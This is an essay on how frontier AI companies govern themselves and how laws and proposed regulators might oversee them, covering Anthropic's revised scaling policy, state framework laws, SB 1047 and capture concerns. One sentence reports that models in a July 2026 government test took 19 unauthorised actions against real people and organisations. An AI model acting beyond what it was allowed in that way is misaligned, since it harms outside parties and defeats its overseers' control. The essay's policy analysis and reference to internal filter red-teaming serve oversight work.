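Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. It also largely assesses its own progress on the Roadmap. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), one goal was to become better at finding ways around its own filters than all the outside participants in its bounty programmes combined. The company made the comparison itself and declared the goal met in October 2026, nearly three months early.

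Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They point out that the clause about competitors had always made the promise conditional, and they doubt that Anthropic would have paused. They think that keeping the promise and invoking the clause later would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. They prefer an honest policy, and they welcome the reports on models that the public cannot yet use. But they also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the added disclosure. They argue that an actual pause would have shown governments that the danger was serious in a way no report can. They add that if regulation is the only solution to the collective-action problem, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder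 for it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI companies closely, was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing of the company's attempt to bind itself voluntarily that "the experiment is over." He agreed that withdrawing the promise openly was better than quietly breaking it later, but he held that Anthropic had broken its word to people who had relied on it. The old clause had covered cases where a competitor crossed a threshold first and Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would be small, while the new policy allows Anthropic to cross first.

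Much of the anger was about how Anthropic's staff had described the policy. Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, telling a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, recalled more than a dozen times when employees told him that the policy bound them. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, conceded that he and colleagues had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were and that this deserved criticism.

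Another critic, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, said that people had used these promises to argue for voluntary if-then commitments when governments were more open to hard regulation. If so, the promises did some damage whether or not Anthropic kept them. Thomas replied that the intention was the opposite, to show that such rules worked so that legislators could adopt them. In 2023, Amodei had called the policies a prototype for regulation. Both accounts could be true, since testing a prototype can delay a law and still shape the one that follows.

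Anthropic has revised the policy four more times, most recently in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July. One threshold applies when AI is likely to be responsible for doubling the pace of AI progress, so that a year brings as much as two years would have. If progress normally amounts to a ninefold gain a year, doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

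Anthropic disclosed this in an amended prospectus for its planned share sale. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. The old policy would probably have required either security against theft by states at this point or a pause. Under the new policy, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development, search the logs for threats, pursue ambitious security research, and publish its findings with outside review.

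At the end of the month, Anthropic nevertheless postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January, and moved more than 100 technical staff to work such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). This counts against the most cynical reading of version 3.0. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, though six weeks may not be long enough to qualify. No published rule set the length of the delay, and Anthropic can end it when it chooses.

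### The laws that require a framework

Three American states have passed laws requiring frontier developers to publish a safety framework. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires those with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar publication requirement, but developers must report incidents within 72 hours and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

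Unlike the Seoul commitments, these laws can penalize a company for ignoring its own framework. But the company still largely decides where to set the thresholds, which safeguards to require and whether any result would make it stop. California lets a developer rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. A cautious company that makes precise promises therefore takes on more legal risk than one that promises little. The vagueness that Stelling and colleagues found may also make it hard for Illinois's auditors to check compliance.

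Anthropic meets the state requirements through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and says it wants to keep its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy for the risks it considers most important. California can presumably penalise Anthropic for departing from the compliance document, but not for breaking a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

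## Why company leaders defended self-governance, and what they ask for now

California passed the first of those laws two years after Anthropic published its policy. In the meantime, company leaders gave several reasons why governments should wait or leave the details to the industry. Some of these leaders also asked for licences and compulsory tests, so their preferences are hard to judge without looking at how they responded to actual bills.

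### The reasons for waiting

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a law passed in 2023 or 2024 would probably have targeted the wrong risks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he recalled that the company already expected AI to help people make biological weapons one day but did not know how best to test for the danger. He had seen the problem in Anthropic's own safety policy. When a company fixes its requirements in advance, he wrote, the ones that hardly matter can end up taking 95% of its compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are left out. Such mistakes are harder to correct in a statute than in a company's policy.

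However, a statute can let an agency choose and update the tests instead of listing them, or require companies to publish and follow their own procedures. Amodei also mentions the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often can't foresee a technology's effects until they are hard to manage. The dilemma is at least as good a reason to act early as to wait.

He also complains that legislatures are slow, and compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Congress can take several years to pass a law, and AI changes enormously in that time, but that is a reason for Congress to start sooner. Elected bodies can also act faster. Cambridge went from its first hearing on recombinant DNA to an ordinance in under eight months. Procedure isn't the only obstacle in Washington, either. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles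 for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, attributes much of the recent inaction to Republicans following President Trump's lead.

Eric Schmidt, a former chairman of Google, doubted in May 2023 that officials knew enough. According to Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*, he said that nobody in government could get AI oversight right and that he would rather have the companies "define reasonable boundaries". Brookings agrees that the government's expertise and statutes are out of date, but concludes that it needs better ones, with legal enforcement. Governments can hire experts. Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most advanced models, although in one set of tests in July 2026 the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. The American equivalent has had more trouble keeping its leaders. The Trump administration replaced its first choice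 to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) because he had once worked for Anthropic, and the next director resigned after about three months, according to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*

Amodei made a more hopeful argument at the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where he called policies like Anthropic's a prototype for regulation. He argued that companies would copy and improve on one another's policies, and governments could then turn the best parts into compulsory testing and auditing. He calls this competition a "race to the top". As an example, Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when candidates join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice.

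This has partly worked, since other companies copied the idea of a safety framework and three states now require one. But competition can also weaken safety commitments, and Anthropic cited its competitors when it dropped its promise to pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, which encourages everyone else to go faster, and that even its own safety standard is "woefully inadequate". Amodei now says no one should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because a single careless company could put the public at risk.

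Leaders also warn that the United States would lose its lead over China if rules were strict or differed from state to state. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, used this argument against a California bill in August 2024. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in August 2026 that delaying a release "even by a month" could be enough to lose the lead. The concern is serious, because in July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which almost equalled the best American models. In response, Amodei proposes combining regulation at home with tighter controls on chip exports and better protection of model weights. That might make up for a delay of weeks or months. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and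 so would probably require an agreement with China.

In a post that September, Zuckerberg (2026) also argued that the market already gives companies much of the incentive they need to make their models safe, because people won't use agents that disobey them and companies face heavy liability if their models cause harm. He added that Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and had not asked anyone else to do the same. But customers only punish failures that hurt them. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack is happy with an obedient model, and the damages from a large enough catastrophe would exceed what any company could pay.

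### Early calls for regulation

On 16 May 2023, two months before the White House pledges, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed to a Senate subcommittee a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could withdraw a licence from a company that broke safety standards. Microsoft published a similar plan the same month. According to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), it called for a new regulator to license the deployment of powerful models and the data centres that trained them.

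In November 2024, Amodei said at a meeting in San Francisco that safety testing had to become mandatory, but that the government would need to be careful about how it did this. He pointed out that nobody could verify that companies were following their published plans.

These requests went well beyond anything the companies had promised voluntarily, so their leaders have not always opposed binding rules. But Congress was not close to creating a licensing agency in 2023, and Altman risked little by asking for one. By May 2025 he had changed his mind. He told another Senate hearing that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI.

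### SB 1047 and federal preemption

California's SB 1047 was the first serious test. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire an independent auditor every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. It left the companies to write most of the technical content themselves, so Amodei's argument about fixed lists of requirements had less force against it than against a more detailed law.

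OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. In his letter, Kwon argued that the federal government should set such rules and that the bill might drive engineers and companies out of California. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision and that Congress had not acted. Meta objected that the bill would hold developers of open models responsible for what other people did with them. This complaint was more specific, because a company cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them.

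In July 2024, Anthropic asked the state to drop a proposed new agency and to rely mostly on penalising companies after harm had occurred, instead of enforcing the rules beforehand. The legislature made many of the changes it requested, and in August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. He has since said he has mixed feelings about it. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of the leading companies. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

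The companies also disagreed about preemption, in which a federal law cancels or blocks state laws on the same subject. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration for relief from state AI laws in return for companies' voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Google also asked for preemption of state laws on frontier models. That spring Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation, with no federal rules to replace it. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had urged the Senate to pass the freeze. Amodei argued publicly against it and asked for a national transparency standard instead. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he thought ten years was far too long given how fast the technology was moving. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze.

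The companies' positions have since softened. OpenAI now favours what it calls "reverse federalism", in which state laws serve as a bridge to a national standard. Google has supported some state laws on safety frameworks but wants the federal government to lead on national security. Pielemeier and colleagues find no explicit position on preemption in Google's main policy paper. Anthropic accepts preemption only if a federal law is at least as strong as its own proposal, and *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of that proposal, adds that any preemption should be "surgical". In November 2026 Amodei went further and wrote that a federal law should set a minimum that states are free to exceed in most areas.

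Overall, OpenAI's conduct fits a preference for voluntary rules better than Altman's 2023 testimony does. Google and Meta fought the bill that would have bound them soonest. Anthropic supported more regulation than the others, but in 2024 it argued against letting regulators act before any harm occurs, which it now asks for. It says the risks have become clearer, which is true, but it can also absorb the cost of complying much more easily now.

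Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left OpenAI's board in November 2023, after the directors dismissed Altman and he returned within days. In The Economist in May 2024, they wrote that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". OpenAI's non-profit board had legal control of the company but still could not remove the chief executive. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board afterwards, replied that an outside law firm had found that concerns about product safety did not cause the dismissal. That finding weakens the case as evidence about safety, but not as evidence about financial pressure, since investors and employees with a financial stake had helped to reverse the board's decision.

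### Who would decide under the 2026 proposals

By the summer of 2026 Washington was already intervening without a law. In June an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. OpenAI then agreed to limit GPT-5.6 at launch to customers the government had vetted. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Companies that fear such orders have a practical reason to want a predictable law.

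In his June essay, Amodei proposes giving the government the final say over the release of powerful AI models. He bases the system on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. A qualified outside body would test each powerful model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government licenses and inspects. The government could block the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, but only on these four grounds and with protections against political favouritism.

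Amodei's outline of 30 November goes further. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. The government could block training and internal use as well as release. A "speed limit" would make a company wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a technology newsletter, contrasts the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes for the law with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself. Amodei would also let the law slow the whole industry, but he still opposes stopping development altogether.

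In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, Hassabis proposed a self-regulatory organisation modelled on FINRA. Companies would provide most of its funding, and the federal government would oversee the organisation. He told Axios that independent members should hold a majority on its board, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. At first companies would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release and would still decide whether to release them. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown. Hassabis wrote that the mandatory stage "could quickly follow", but did not say who would decide that the tests were ready. Yoshua Bengio asked for a clear plan for moving between the two stages.

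In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) had set out the company's own version, a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. Independent directors and industry representatives would sit on its board, and a government agency would supervise the organisation and hold a final veto. Before releasing a much more capable model, a company would attest that it had followed its own safety framework. Auditors would check this once a year, at first looking only at whether the company had followed its procedures. The company could respond to their findings before they finished the report, which would go to FARO confidentially. Pielemeier and colleagues describe this as certification rather than a discretionary power to block a model, so the company would decide when to release, at least for some time.

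In the Financial Times, Altman proposed an American-led international forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. It would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and would use access to frontier models and markets to make members comply, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. That would give the forum, and especially the United States, considerable power over who could use the technology. OpenAI's less definite domestic agenda would build up CAISI as the government's main testing body, but does not address whether CAISI could stop a release. In September the company backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require outside evaluators inside frontier companies. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned in Rubio-Licht (2026), *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers cannot change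 companies' behaviour unless someone can make the companies fix what the testers find.

Meta rejects review before release and would instead give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. Officials would learn about dangers early, but the company would decide whether to release the model. Zuckerberg's *The Future is for Everyone* argues that safety comes from a balance of power and that concentrating control over AI is itself dangerous. Amodei shares some of this worry and thinks that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI.

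### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, often in a way that keeps out competitors. Toner and McCauley warned in 2024 that Altman's calls for regulation might serve his own interests. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security staff to get through a complicated certification process, while a start-up does not.

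The defenders answer that small companies would be exempt. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's proposal applies to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and only if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. Hassabis would exempt any model below the frontier. These thresholds exempt most start-ups, but not a well-funded one about to catch up. Limiting the pace of the whole industry might also preserve the current ranking of companies, even if it costs the leaders money.

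The more serious problem is who runs the regulator. FINRA's critics say it favours the brokerages that fund it. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply properly. Kahn also cites a consultancy, SLCG, which thought at least 13 brokerages deserved FINRA's "restricted" label for high-risk firms. FINRA gave the label to none in its first year with that power.

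Google and Hassabis have a reasonable answer on expertise, because an industry-funded body could pay enough to hire people who understand the models. But both would also give industry seats on the board, and Google would keep audits confidential, so outsiders would struggle to tell if they were too lenient. Among the plans that include a regulator, Google's is therefore the most exposed to industry capture. Anthropic's is better protected. It would assign testers at random so that companies could not choose lenient ones, and Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they have complied with the law. It would be odd for a company seeking a law to protect itself to ask for stricter state laws and lawsuits as well. However, an agency can still come to depend on the industry for staff and information, and Anthropic helped draw up the list of dangers the agency could act on.

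Critics have better evidence in an August 2026 agreement than in any of the essays. The White House and leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary framework for reviewing new models, which the White House does not plan to publish. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that only a handful of companies were present when officials explained the framework. Smaller developers feared that customers would come to prefer "government-approved" models from the largest firms.

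### What part citizens would have

Americans don't have much faith in either the government or companies on AI. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 US adults in August 2024, 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use it responsibly. Still, 58% were more concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% were more concerned that it would go too far. Pew did not ask people to choose whether legislators, experts or companies should write the rules, so the survey shows support for stronger regulation more clearly than for any of these options.

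None of the leaders' plans gives ordinary citizens a seat. Amodei's would give them influence through elections, and perhaps through public comments on the agency's rules. His stance on preemption would also leave voters able to ask a state legislature for more. Hassabis wrote that questions about values and the future economy "cannot and should not be left to technologists alone", but he would leave the testing of models, and possibly the decision to slow down, to a board made up largely of experts. He could add lay members without changing much else, as Califano did with the NIH's committee in the 1970s. Google's plan gives the public less, since people could not read the audit reports. Altman's forum would be even further removed from the public, and people outside the United States would have to rely on their governments' influence over a US-led body. Zuckerberg would give people power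 as users of AI, which would not help someone harmed by another person's use of it.

Other proposals would involve more people. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) calls for rules that include civil society representatives and give a voice to creators, users and people affected by AI. Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI so that people can see and question its work.

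Voters may have more effect through ordinary elections. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and a spokesperson for Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer said AI would be a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expects Democrats to try to regulate AI and the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.
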